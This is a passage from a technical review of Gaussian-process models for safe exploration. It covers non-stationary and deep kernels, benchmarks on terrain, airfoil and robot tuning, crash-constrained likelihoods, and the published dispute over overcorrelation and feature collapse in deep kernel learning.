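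Their main benchmark used four other terrains from a NASA radar survey. The first rises from a plain to rocky ridges. The second is an almost flat lakebed with two spots where the elevation changes sharply, the closest of the four to a plateau with a cliff. The third is mostly smooth, with a river and a narrow rugged strip, and the fourth is flat on one side and rugged on the other. A simulated robot took 700 noisy samples of each terrain, the first 50 along a preset path, and each model predicted the elevation at 2,500 grid points.

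The team compared the Attentive Kernel with a squared-exponential kernel, a Gibbs kernel whose lengthscale function is a small neural network, and a deep kernel, which uses a neural network as the warp. They chose the sampling locations in three ways. The "random" method picks locations at random, the "uncertain" method picks the most uncertain of 1,000 random candidates, and in the "robot" method, a robot weighs uncertainty against distance and takes samples as it travels.

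In the table, the first number in each cell is the squared error divided by the variance of the true elevations, so predicting the average everywhere scores about 1. The second is the log loss, which for a true elevation $y$, a predicted mean $\mu$ and a variance $\nu$ is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\nu) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\nu}.$$

The log loss is high if the prediction is wrong and its error bar is narrow, or if the error bar is needlessly wide. Both scores are averages over the whole course of sampling and over ten runs, and lower is better.

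| Terrain | Sampling | Squared exponential | Attentive | Gibbs | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and ridges | random | 0.133 / 4.59 | 0.111 / 4.34 | 0.133 / 4.50 | 0.137 / 4.62 |
| | uncertain | 0.141 / 4.61 | 0.101 / 4.36 | 0.137 / 4.59 | 0.133 / 4.59 |
| | robot | 0.145 / 4.63 | 0.114 / 4.41 | 0.143 / 4.61 | 0.138 / 4.61 |
| Lakebed | random | 0.071 / 3.87 | 0.060 / 3.62 | 0.072 / 3.83 | 0.066 / 3.81 |
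| | uncertain | 0.078 / 3.96 | 0.051 / 3.74 | 0.080 / 3.98 | 0.07 / 3.9 |
| | robot | 0.077 / 3.94 | 0.066 / 3.78 | 0.076 / 3.91 | 0.070 / 3.85 |
| Smooth with a river | random | 0.165 / 4.37 | 0.141 / 4.03 | 0.18 / 4.24 | 0.20 / 4.41 |
| | uncertain | 0.147 / 4.36 | 0.108 / 4.16 | 0.129 / 4.30 | 0.16 / 4.35 |
| | robot | 0.160 / 4.39 | 0.132 / 4.15 | 0.138 / 4.30 | 0.17 / 4.41 |
| Half flat, half rugged | random | 0.226 / 4.77 | 0.190 / 4.43 | 0.221 / 4.72 | 0.234 / 4.78 |
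| | uncertain | 0.215 / 4.75 | 0.178 / 4.56 | 0.204 / 4.71 | 0.22 / 4.76 |
| | robot | 0.223 / 4.76 | 0.185 / 4.48 | 0.212 / 4.73 | 0.236 / 4.78 |

The Attentive Kernel has the best scores in every row. With random samples, its error is 15 to 17 per cent below the stationary kernel's. Its log loss is 0.25 to 0.34 lower, which means it gave the true elevations a probability density 28 to 40 per cent higher on average.

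The other two non-stationary kernels did much worse, so letting the smoothness vary is not enough. With random samples, the Gibbs kernel was no more accurate than the stationary one overall, and the deep kernel was less accurate on three of the four terrains. On the half-rugged terrain, the Gibbs kernel learned short lengthscales in one corner instead of in the rugged region. The deep kernel tended to link places far apart, and on the river terrain it joined two separate high spots. Chen and colleagues explain that the network changes the geometry of the input space, so correlation no longer follows distance on the ground.

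Sampling at the most uncertain locations rather than at random reduced the Attentive Kernel's error by 6 to 23 per cent. The stationary kernel's error fell on two terrains and rose on the other two. On the lakebed, few random samples landed on the two sharp changes. Sampling where the Attentive Kernel was most uncertain produced more samples from the complex areas, and the kernel's advantage over the stationary kernel grew from 15 to 35 per cent, but a safety rule would tend to forbid such samples.

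The evidence on error bars is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. When the Attentive Kernel chose its own samples, its log loss rose on all four terrains, though only slightly on the first. However, the uncertainty score that Chen and colleagues emphasise improved. On the river terrain, for example, it fell from −1.28 to −1.55, while the log loss rose from 4.03 to 4.16. Their score is the kernel's log loss minus that of a crude model that predicts the mean and variance of the samples everywhere. If a kernel collects most of its samples in rugged areas, the crude model gets worse, which makes the kernel look better.

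The team also removed parts of the Attentive Kernel to see which mattered. Performance fell sharply without the blend of lengthscales, but did not obviously change without the mask, which stops the model from using readings across a sharp transition. Chen and colleagues still expect the mask to help at such transitions and point out that an average over the whole map can hide an improvement in a small area. Such an average can also hide errors near a safety boundary. Performance was stable across most settings, and the team recommends between five and ten fixed lengthscales. Experiments with the Attentive Kernel took about three times as long as those with the stationary kernel.

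In a field trial, a small boat with a downward-pointing sonar mapped an 80-by-88-metre area of a flooded quarry. It took most of its samples in two areas where the depth varied a lot and needed few on the flat bottom between them. The team ran only the Attentive Kernel there, so the trial shows that the method works on a real boat but does not compare it with a stationary kernel. Neither the boat nor the simulated robot had any forbidden locations.

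### A wing section near the speed of sound

In the airfoil study, Booth and colleagues simulated airflow past an RAE-2822 airfoil, a standard wing cross-section, at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed of sound. The output was the ratio of lift to drag, which shock waves at these speeds can change abruptly. A ratio below 3 counted as a failure because the aircraft would burn too much fuel. The seven inputs were the angle of attack, the speed, the Reynolds number (which compares inertia with viscosity in the flow) and four parameters for the wing's shape. Each simulation took 20 to 30 minutes on one processor, or about 150 seconds on eight.

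The team fitted three models to 500 runs spread evenly over the inputs and tested them on another 4,500. They repeated this ten times. One model was a stationary Gaussian process fitted by maximum likelihood. The other two were deep Gaussian processes. The *sampled* version, described earlier, averages over many warps. The *variational* version replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution found by optimisation.

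The sampled deep model had a lower prediction error than the stationary model and a better continuous ranked probability score, which penalises a predicted distribution for being far from the true value or too spread out. It also did well on sensitivity (the share of failures it identifies) and specificity (the share of acceptable conditions it identifies). The variational model's results on these tests were disappointing. Booth and colleagues attribute this mainly to an approximation that loses detail by summarising the data with a smaller set of points, but they say more tuning might have helped.

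Sensitivity matters more than specificity for a safety decision because a missed failure is an unsafe setting that the model classifies as safe. However, Booth and colleagues classified each condition by whether the predicted mean was above or below 3. A safety rule first subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, so these two scores don't measure whether the error bars are wide enough for that rule.

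The team then used the sampled deep model to choose simulations near the boundary. If a condition fails when the output is below $h$, the model's probability of failure is

$$p(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. A common search rule picks the point with the highest entropy, $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$. The entropy is at its maximum wherever the mean equals the threshold, even if the error bar there is tiny. The rule therefore keeps sampling a stretch of boundary that it already knows well. To avoid this, Booth and colleagues scored each candidate on both its entropy and its standard deviation. They kept the candidates that no other candidate beat on both scores, and chose one of those at random.

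This search started with 100 runs and by 200 had outperformed the models fitted to 500 evenly spread runs, saving nearly 12 hours of computing. All the failures were at low angles of attack and high speeds, and the search concentrated there. The team ran the search on the airfoil only with the sampled deep model, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the model and how much from the search.

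A test on the plateau function that the team used to illustrate the deep model does separate them. The function is

$$f(x) = 2\,\Phi\!\Big(\sqrt2\,\big(-4-3\textstyle\sum_i x_i\big)\Big)-1,$$

with every input between −2 and 2 and failure where $f(x) > 0$. With two inputs, $f$ is close to 1 in one corner of the square and close to −1 over most of the rest. The boundary is an oblique line, and almost the whole drop occurs in a strip about a sixth as wide as the square. The failures cover about 22 per cent of the area.

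The sampled deep model and a stationary Gaussian process with sampled lengthscales each started from 5 runs and added 25 using the same search rule. Over 50 repetitions, their median sensitivity was similar at first, but the deep model's soon became higher and stayed higher. The difference appeared larger with five inputs and 150 runs. This is good evidence that a non-stationary model locates a steep boundary with fewer experiments. But adding a third layer did not improve the median further and gave worse results in the worst repetitions, which Booth and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

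They also caution that they chose test functions whose failure boundaries lie on or near the steep parts. If the failure region is very small or its boundary is simple, a stationary model may be good enough. If the function is equally smooth everywhere, a deep model may overfit.

This kind of search would be dangerous on hardware because it favours settings where the model's predicted probability of failure is 50 per cent. A lower-confidence-bound rule with $\beta = 2$ permits a setting only if that probability is at most 2.3 per cent.

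### When a crash returns no reading

The airfoil simulator returns a lift-to-drag ratio even for conditions that fail, but a robot that falls over may return no useful measurement. Stenger and Abel (2022) explain in *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems* that the quantity to be optimised may be steep or discontinuous at the edge between stable and unstable settings, which makes it hard to model with a Gaussian process. They add that if the engineer records each crash as a fixed bad score, the artificial jump in the data shortens the fitted lengthscale and makes predictions worse even far from the crash.

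Stenger and Abel replace the bad score with a *virtual data point*. They fit the model to the successful trials only and predict the cost at the crashed setting. They then record a pessimistic value equal to the predicted mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, capped at the highest cost among the successful trials. This steers the search away from the crash without breaking the kernel's smoothness assumption.

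They report that virtual data points made Bayesian optimisation more efficient than the standard version. Their benchmark compared 11 versions of Bayesian optimisation with seven other search methods on ten simulated tuning problems. Pattern search, which doesn't use a Gaussian process, performed best on problems with two parameters. A hybrid of pattern search and Bayesian optimisation performed best on those with three to five. These methods improved controller performance by 6.6 per cent on average compared with random search.

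Virtual data points were not meant to model safety and would do it poorly. In the worked example, the machine's three successful readings are all 1. If it crashes at $x = 0.3$, the cap on pessimism sets the virtual reading there to 1 as well, so the model would treat the crashed setting as no less safe than the plateau.

Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, keep the information that a crash provides. Their Gaussian process learns from measured values when a trial succeeds and from a label when it fails. In their notation high values are dangerous, but the model works the same way for a safety function $g$ that must stay above $h$. The likelihood of a successful trial with reading $y$ is

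$$p(y, \text{success} \mid g) = \begin{cases} \mathcal N(y;\, g, \lambda) & \text{if } g \ge h,\\ 0 & \text{if } g < h, \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the noise variance, and the likelihood of a crash is

$$p(\text{crash} \mid g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g \ge h,\\ 1 & \text{if } g < h. \end{cases}$$

A crash therefore rules out every value above the threshold but does not favour any particular value below it. The posterior is no longer Gaussian, so Marco and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian with matching moments.

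After readings of 1 at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, a Matérn-3/2 kernel with lengthscale 0.2 predicts 0.74 at $x = 0.3$, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Suppose the machine then crashes at that setting and returns no reading. Labelling the crash as a value below 0 removes the part of the distribution above 0, which changes the mean to −0.28 and the standard deviation to 0.24. The prediction is now on the correct side of the threshold, and the engineer did not have to invent a bad score for the crash.

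The model can also estimate the threshold $h$ together with the lengthscale, using a prior that allows only thresholds worse than every successful reading. This helps when an engineer can measure the cause of a crash but does not know the level that triggers it.

Marco and colleagues had this problem with Solo, a four-legged robot they were teaching to jump. Higher jumps draw more current, and too much current shuts down the motors mid-jump. The team tuned four controller gains over 50 jumps, some of which ended in crashes. The best jump raised the robot's body to 0.78 metres, compared with 0.65 metres after manual tuning in earlier work. It drew a combined peak current of about 104 amperes, and the model estimated the limit at 112. The best settings were close to the ones that crashed, so an engineer who set the limit too low might never have found them.

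The robot could survive these crashes. Marco and colleagues restrict the method to failures that are "undesired but not catastrophic". If no crash has occurred, the method has no labels to learn from.

### Replacing the Gaussian process at the boundary

In *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (2024), Tian, Zuniga and colleagues model the boundary with neural networks instead. They argue that the usual kernels represent sharp boundaries poorly, even with fitted parameters.

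Their model is a *deep ensemble*, a set of small neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network estimates the probability that a design is feasible. The average of these estimates, $C(x)$, is the prediction, and their standard deviation, $\sigma_E(x)$, measures the uncertainty. The usual loss for classification gave poorly calibrated uncertainty and worse search results, so the team used a loss from variational inference.

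They tested the method on three artificial functions and nine engineering design problems, such as a welded beam, a pressure vessel and a speed reducer. The problems had between 2 and 30 inputs, and each run was limited to 200 trials. In all nine engineering problems, the best design was on the boundary of the feasible region, so the boundary is worth searching.

Replacing the ensemble with a Gaussian process, while keeping the rest of the method, made the results significantly worse on half of the 12 problems. The ensemble also classified 10,000 random designs more accurately than the Gaussian process on every problem. The complete method performed consistently well against its competitors, although one was slightly better on the problem with 30 inputs.

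The method uses uncertainty in the opposite way to a safety rule. It considers a design if

$$C(x) \ge 0.5 - \sigma_E(x),$$

so greater uncertainty makes the rule more permissive. For example, a design with a feasibility estimate of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.2 qualifies, although the ensemble considers it more likely to fail than to succeed. Tian and colleagues want some trials on the infeasible side because these improve the map of the boundary. They acknowledge that they ignore the cost of failed trials, such as a burnt-out motor.

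A stricter cut-off alone would not make the ensemble safe. A safe explorer on a plateau collects only successes, and each network can fit those perfectly by predicting success everywhere. The networks might then all predict success beyond the edge of the plateau, where they have no data.

### Counting unsafe trials

Marco and colleagues also counted safe trials in simulation, comparing their method with several others on three standard test functions. They ran each method 100 times, with 100 trials per run. A separate safety function divided the inputs into alternating safe and unsafe blocks, so half of the space was safe. The table gives the average percentage of safe trials.

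| Method | Information from an unsafe trial | 10 inputs | 6 inputs | 2 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimisation with a penalty (three versions) | an artificial bad score | 50–53 | 64–65 | 69–70 |
| Combined labels and values | a label | 77.9 | 69.4 | 79.4 |
| PIBU, a cautious local search | a label | 86.1 | 80.9 | 96.1 |
| Constrained expected improvement | the true value | 92.9 | 48.1 | 75.1 |
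| SafeOpt | the true value | not run | not run | 100 |

Random sampling would be safe 50 per cent of the time, so in ten dimensions the penalties barely helped. SafeOpt, the only method here designed to forbid unsafe trials, ran no unsafe trials. But it never left the safe block where it started, so it missed better settings elsewhere. The team could not run it with six or ten inputs because it scales poorly as the number of inputs grows.

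All the Gaussian processes used a stationary Matérn-5/2 kernel, so these differences come from the methods rather than from the kernels' smoothness assumptions. The safety function was a product of sine waves that repeats across the whole space, which suits a stationary kernel well. It has no plateau with a cliff, so the benchmark cannot show whether a non-stationary kernel would have prevented any unsafe trials.

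The terrain and airfoil results do not answer this question either, because a more accurate map of the boundary does not guarantee fewer violations. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 settings and wrongly labels 50 unsafe ones as safe, an error rate of 0.5 per cent. If all 50 are among the 200 settings at the edge of the safe region that the algorithm might test next to expand it, a quarter of those 200 are unsafe. Safe exploration selects its tests from this edge, so its violation rate can be far higher than the error rate over the whole map.

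A direct test would run the same safe-exploration algorithm with a stationary and a non-stationary kernel, using the same starting points, $\beta$ and number of trials. It would have to measure both how many unsafe trials each version made and how much of the safe region it explored. If the test counted only unsafe trials, an algorithm with needlessly short lengthscales could score well by staying where it started, as SafeOpt did in the benchmark.

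## Why can a neural-network kernel report almost no uncertainty?

On the river terrain, the deep kernel joined two separate high spots because its neural network had changed which places counted as close. A network can also treat an untried setting beyond the edge of a plateau as close to a tested setting on it, which shrinks the error bar at the untried setting almost to zero. Both sides of a published dispute accept that deep kernels can overfit, but they disagree about whether the marginal likelihood, the usual training objective, drives the correlations up. Whether it does depends on the readings, and plateau readings are among the least favourable.

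### A warp made by a neural network

A *deep kernel* applies an ordinary kernel $k$ to the outputs of a neural network:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x,x') = k\big(w_\theta(x),\, w_\theta(x')\big).$$

Here $w_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and its outputs are the *features*. The network is an input warp with far more parameters than a Beta warp, and it is usually not guaranteed to be one-to-one.

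The base kernel $k$ is stationary on the features, but the deep kernel is non-stationary on the original inputs. With a nonlinear network, shifting both inputs by the same amount generally changes the distance between their features. A very small network is enough to show this:

$$w(x) = x + a\,\max(0,\; x-0.2).$$

The second term is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block that outputs zero unless its input is positive. With the weight $a = 4$, the slope is 1 up to 0.2 and 5 beyond it, as in the earlier warp example. The features of 0 and 0.1 are 0.1 apart, while those of 0.3 and 0.4 are 0.5 apart. A single lengthscale on the features therefore gives an input lengthscale one fifth as long beyond the edge as before it.

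With several inputs, the features of two nearby settings satisfy

$$\|w_\theta(x)-w_\theta(x')\|^2 \approx (x-x')^\top J(x)^\top J(x)\,(x-x'),$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of the network's slopes at $x$. The local lengthscale can differ from one direction to another, so a network can fit an oblique or curved boundary that a Beta warp cannot.

Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, traces the idea to Salakhutdinov and Hinton in 2007, who first trained the network by another method and then adjusted it using the marginal likelihood. Calandra and colleagues later used the marginal likelihood throughout training. Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) named the method in *Deep Kernel Learning* and made it fast enough for a data set with two million examples.

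Putting a kernel on top of a neural network can make predictions more accurate. On Kin40k, a benchmark with 40,000 readings and eight inputs, an approximate Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel had a root mean squared error of 0.34. A neural network had an error of 0.11, and the same kernel on top of a network had an error of 0.05. Root mean squared error measures how accurate the predictions are, but not whether the error bars are right.

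For data sets with fewer than 6,000 readings, Wilson and colleagues used a network with hidden layers of 1,000, 500 and 50 units and two outputs. Even with a single input, this network has more than half a million weights, whereas a stationary kernel can have as few as two parameters. They chose all the weights and the base kernel's parameters by maximising the marginal likelihood. They claimed that this needs no regularisation or cross-validation because the model's complexity is "automatically calibrated through the marginal likelihood of the Gaussian process". The method therefore relies on the marginal likelihood's complexity penalty to prevent overfitting.

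The training signal reaches the weights through the kernel matrix. If $\mathbf{K}$ is that matrix with the noise variance included, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(\mathbf{y})}{\partial \mathbf{K}} = \tfrac12\left(\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{y}\mathbf{y}^\top\mathbf{K}^{-1} - \mathbf{K}^{-1}\right),$$

and the chain rule converts it into a change in each weight. Every entry of $\mathbf{K}$ compares two measured settings. Training therefore never compares a measured setting with an untried one, and the feature of an untried setting is a by-product of weights that the fit chose for other reasons.

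### One weight and the step to 0.3

In the running example, the engineer has one noise-free reading of 1 at $x = 0$, and the true value at 0.3 is −1. Suppose the model uses the small network above with a squared-exponential kernel. The amplitude and the lengthscale on the features are both 1, and $\beta = 2$. The network maps 0 to 0 for any value of $a$, so the verdict depends on where it maps 0.3.

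| Weight $a$ | Feature of 0.3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Step to 0.3 | Distance of the truth below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.783 | 0.622 | −0.46 | forbidden | 2.9 standard deviations |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.956 | 0.293 | 0.37 | permitted | 6.7 standard deviations |
| −2 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.80 | permitted | 20 standard deviations |
| −2.9 | 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.98 | permitted | 200 standard deviations |

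In the third row, the inputs are still 0.3 apart but their features are only 0.1 apart. The correlation is $\exp(-0.1^2/2) = 0.995$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.10 and a lower bound of 0.80. The rule allows the step even though the true value is 20 standard deviations below the mean. When the features are close together, the standard deviation almost equals the distance between them, measured in lengthscales, so a network that halves this distance also halves the standard deviation.

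More readings on the plateau would not correct the network's mapping beyond it, just as they would not correct a Beta warp. The ReLU outputs zero at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the gradient with respect to $a$ is zero and training leaves this weight at its starting value, which is usually random. If that value is −2, the three readings make the verdict worse, because the network maps 0.3 to the same value as the measured setting 0.1, and the standard deviation at 0.3 drops to zero.

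### The data-fit term after training

In this example, the marginal likelihood has no effect on the weight that matters. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) argues that with many weights, the marginal likelihood favours networks that correlate the data points too strongly. The argument starts from Proposition 1, a result about the amplitude $\kappa$.

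Write the kernel matrix as $\mathbf{K}_n = \kappa^2\hat{\mathbf{K}}$ and the noise variance as $\lambda = \kappa^2\hat\lambda$. For a kernel with the same amplitude everywhere, $\hat{\mathbf{K}}$ contains the correlations, and $\hat\lambda$ is the noise relative to the squared amplitude. With $\mathbf{A} = \hat{\mathbf{K}} + \hat\lambda\mathbf{I}$, the log marginal likelihood of $n$ readings is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac{n}{2}\log\kappa^2 - \tfrac12\log\det\mathbf{A} - \frac{1}{2\kappa^2}\,\mathbf{y}^\top\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

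At the best amplitude, the derivative with respect to $\kappa^2$ is zero:

$$-\frac{n}{2\kappa^2} + \frac{1}{2\kappa^4}\,\mathbf{y}^\top\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{y} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\kappa^2 = \frac1n\,\mathbf{y}^\top\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

Inserting this amplitude into the data-fit term gives

$$-\frac{1}{2\hat\kappa^2}\,\mathbf{y}^\top\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{y} = -\frac n2.$$

After training, the data-fit term is $-n/2$, where $n$ is the number of readings, for any kernel and any readings that are not all zero. This holds only if training can change both the amplitude and the noise, so it does not apply to a safe explorer that fixes them in advance. Ober and colleagues credit Moore and colleagues with essentially proving the result in 2016, as a way to speed up fitting. In five training runs by Ober and colleagues on 200 readings, the term mostly settled near −100.

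If the data-fit term always ends at the same value, any difference in marginal likelihood between two trained kernels comes from the complexity penalty:

$$\tfrac12\log\det(\mathbf{K}_n+\lambda\mathbf{I}) = \tfrac n2\log\kappa^2 + \tfrac12\log\det\mathbf{A}.$$

Fitting can reduce this penalty by lowering the amplitude or the determinant of $\mathbf{A}$. Ober and colleagues argue that the amplitude cannot fall much, because a smaller one would worsen the data fit. That leaves the determinant, which approaches zero as the correlations approach 1 and the noise becomes small. A kernel with enough parameters can raise the correlations between all the points without worsening the data fit much. They conclude that the marginal likelihood favours correlation everywhere, even between points that there is no reason to correlate.

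The evidence comes from a one-dimensional data set and a network with about 5,350 weights and biases. Plots show the fitted correlation between each of two chosen inputs and every other input. Under a squared-exponential kernel, the correlation fell with distance. Under the deep kernel, it stayed close to 1 across the whole range. Different starting weights led to different fits, and those with the highest marginal likelihood also had the highest correlations. The correlations were higher still on a smaller sample of the same data, which is relevant to safe exploration because it also tends to work with few readings.

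### The amplitude depends on the readings

Four years later, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, objected that the argument treats the best amplitude as a fixed number, although it depends on the correlations and the readings. Inserting its formula into the complexity penalty gives the loss that training minimises, up to a constant:

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{\tfrac n2\log\!\Big(\tfrac1n\,\mathbf{y}^\top\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{y}\Big)}_{\text{amplitude term}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\log\det\mathbf{A}}_{\text{determinant term}}.$$

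The amplitude term contains the readings and rises when they conflict with the correlations. The substitution therefore leaves a data-fit term, which influences every other kernel parameter.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues add that the original argument would also apply to ordinary kernels. Increasing a squared-exponential kernel's lengthscale is enough to shrink the determinant. If shrinking the determinant were the main effect of training, standard Gaussian process fits would be almost straight lines, which they are not.

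Karvonen and Oates's theorem on infinite lengthscales supports this second point for Matérn-type kernels. It also shows that, with a fixed amplitude, the fitted lengthscale is finite if the readings differ from the prior mean by unequal amounts. As the lengthscale grows, the data-fit term worsens as a power of the lengthscale, while the complexity penalty improves only logarithmically.

The 2025 reply concedes that the marginal likelihood can favour a model that predicts badly, and it names overfitting as one way this happens. It contains no new experiments, so it challenges the explanation but does not refute the observed correlations.

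### Testing both arguments on two readings

Two noise-free readings are enough to compare the two arguments. These calculations are worked examples rather than published results. Let the correlation between the settings be $r$, so that $\det\mathbf{A} = 1-r^2$. If both readings equal $c$, the best squared amplitude is $c^2/(1+r)$. If they are $c$ and $-c$, it is $c^2/(1-r)$. The loss is then

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{1-r}{1+r} + \text{constant} \quad\text{(equal readings)},$$

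$$\tfrac12\log\frac{1+r}{1-r} + \text{constant} \quad\text{(opposite readings)}.$$

The table splits the loss into its two terms for readings of size 1.

| Correlation $r$ | Determinant term | Amplitude term, equal readings | Loss, equal readings | Amplitude term, opposite readings | Loss, opposite readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.14 | −0.41 | −0.55 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
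| 0.9 | −0.83 | −0.64 | −1.47 | 2.30 | 1.47 |
| 0.99 | −1.96 | −0.69 | −2.65 | 4.61 | 2.65 |
| 0.999 | −3.11 | −0.69 | −3.80 | 6.91 | 3.80 |

The 2021 argument is right that the determinant term falls as the correlation rises, whatever the readings are. But the reply is also right that the amplitude term matters. When two settings have opposite readings, the amplitude term rises by more than the determinant term falls, so training moves the settings apart. When the readings are equal, training moves the settings closer together, and nothing in the loss limits how close they get, because the loss falls without limit as $r$ approaches 1.

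For two readings $y_1$ and $y_2$ in general, the loss is lowest at

$$r = \frac{2\,y_1 y_2}{y_1^2+y_2^2}.$$

The formula gives a correlation of 0.8 for readings of 1 and 0.5, and 0.994 for readings of 1 and 0.9. To match the second value, a network with a squared-exponential kernel would place the two settings' features about 0.105 lengthscales apart, however far apart the settings themselves are. When the readings have opposite signs, the formula gives a negative correlation, which a squared-exponential kernel cannot produce. The closest the network can get is to place the features far apart.

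Adding a third reading shows that a deep kernel can become overconfident on data where an ordinary kernel does not. Suppose the readings at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are 1, 1 and −1. A squared-exponential kernel on the original inputs must give both neighbouring pairs the same correlation because they are equally spaced. The equal pair favours a high correlation and the opposite pair a low one, and the loss is lowest with no correlation at all. A network can instead move 0.1 and 0.2 ever closer together while keeping 0.3 far away, which lowers the loss without limit.

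With four or more readings, a flexible kernel can strongly correlate even opposite readings, which is closer to what Ober and colleagues observed. Suppose the readings are 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, and the network learns to give each setting a feature equal to its reading. The readings then lie on a straight line when plotted against the features. A kernel with a long lengthscale and a large amplitude fits a straight line well, so the amplitude term rises more slowly than the determinant term falls as the lengthscale grows.

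| Correlation between neighbouring features | Correlation between the settings that read 1 and −1 | Fitted amplitude | Change in loss from zero correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.7 | −0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.2 | −1.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 3.7 | −4.07 |

As the lengthscale grows further, every correlation approaches 1 and the loss keeps falling. The data therefore still affect the fit after the amplitude is optimal, as the reply says. This does not prevent overcorrelation, because a sufficiently flexible network can rearrange the features until the model fits the data well even with near-perfect correlation.

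### What noise changes

Measurement noise limits how much the fit can gain from high correlation. With relative noise $\hat\lambda$, the loss for two equal readings becomes

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{1+\hat\lambda-r}{1+\hat\lambda+r} + \text{constant}.$$

The loss is still lowest at $r = 1$, but it no longer falls without limit. With $\hat\lambda = 0.1$, raising the correlation from 0.9 to 1 reduces it by only 0.37.

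The protection is weaker if the fit also chooses the noise level. For two equal readings, the loss is lowest when the noise is zero, which removes the limit again. For two opposite readings, the loss has one value if the settings are uncorrelated, and it approaches the same value as the function becomes constant and noise accounts for the whole difference. Two readings alone therefore cannot distinguish a cliff from a noisy plateau. An engineer can tell the two apart by repeating a measurement at one setting, since the repeats differ only through noise.

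Noise also keeps the posterior variance above zero. Karvonen and Oates worked out the variance for an infinite lengthscale, and the same algebra applies when a network gives all the settings the same feature. With an amplitude of 1 and $n$ readings, the variance at every such setting is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1+n/\lambda}.$$

The model treats the readings as $n$ repeats of one experiment. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and three readings of 1, any setting with that feature has a standard deviation of 0.058 and a lower bound of 0.88. After 30 readings, the lower bound rises to 0.96. So even when the model includes noise, more plateau readings increase its confidence about settings it should have kept separate.

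### When every reading is safe

These calculations suggest that safe exploration gives a deep kernel particularly bad training data. This is an inference, because neither side of the dispute studied such data. Similar readings from a plateau favour correlations near 1, and the loss on those readings does not rise if the network gives an unseen cliff the same features as the plateau.

The small network showed one way this could happen, because the weight that placed 0.3 never affected the fit. In a larger network, the weights that determine the features on the plateau also affect those beyond it. For example, suppose training compresses the plateau until the network's slope there is 0.1. A ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so it keeps this slope beyond the last reading until the next kink. If there is no kink before 0.3, the feature of 0.3 is 0.03. After a single noise-free reading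 of 1 at 0, the lower bound at 0.3 is 0.94.

A stationary kernel gets an infinite lengthscale when it is fitted to constant readings. Karvonen and Oates know of no good fix except switching to a non-stationary kernel, and they add that some non-stationary kernels may have the same problem when their parameters come from the data. A deep kernel is plausibly one of these, because shrinking its features can have the same effect as a longer lengthscale.

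Subtracting the average reading first, as Ober and colleagues did when normalising their readings, may not solve the problem. The plateau values then scatter around zero and no longer look alike, but the fitted amplitude can be far too small. If the readings are 1.02, 0.98, 1.01 and 0.99, a fit with no correlation gives an amplitude of 0.016. The lower bound is then 0.97 at every untried setting, and a value of −1 is about 126 standard deviations below the mean. If the readings all equal the prior mean exactly, the proof by Karvonen and Oates allows either an infinite lengthscale or an amplitude of zero, and both give zero variance.

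The same problem occurs when each trial is recorded only as safe or unsafe. Training a deep kernel on such labels requires approximating the marginal likelihood, and Ober and colleagues point out that their approximation contains a similar log determinant. Higher correlations can still reduce the loss once the model classifies every measured setting correctly. On a plateau where every trial succeeds, all the labels agree, so they do little to limit these correlations.

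### Overcorrelation, feature collapse and wild extrapolation

Deep kernels can fail through *overcorrelation*, where the fitted kernel assigns near-perfect correlation to settings whose values are not closely related. This makes the posterior variance too small. A stationary kernel with an infinite lengthscale also overcorrelates, even without a neural network.

One cause of overcorrelation is *feature collapse*, a fault in which the network maps distinct settings to nearly the same features. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained without constraints maps points far from the training data to the features of training points. In the example, 0.3 would be mapped to the feature of a plateau setting. Ober and colleagues describe a related form, in which the network squeezes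 all the data onto a surface with fewer dimensions.

The distance between features matters only relative to the lengthscale. Features 0.3 apart with a lengthscale of 3 give the same correlation as features 0.1 apart with a lengthscale of 1. A kernel can therefore assign too high a correlation to inputs even if their features look well separated.

Giving two settings the same feature can also be correct. If a machine's safety depends only on the sum of its two parameters, a network can correctly map the settings (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2) to the same feature, and a safe reading at one shows that the other is safe too. If safety also depends on the difference between the parameters, the same network is dangerous. When all the readings come from a region where the difference has no effect, the data cannot show which case applies.

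The literature still treats feature collapse and overconfident predictions as basic problems of the method. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) cites both as reasons to constrain the network. A later section covers this repair.

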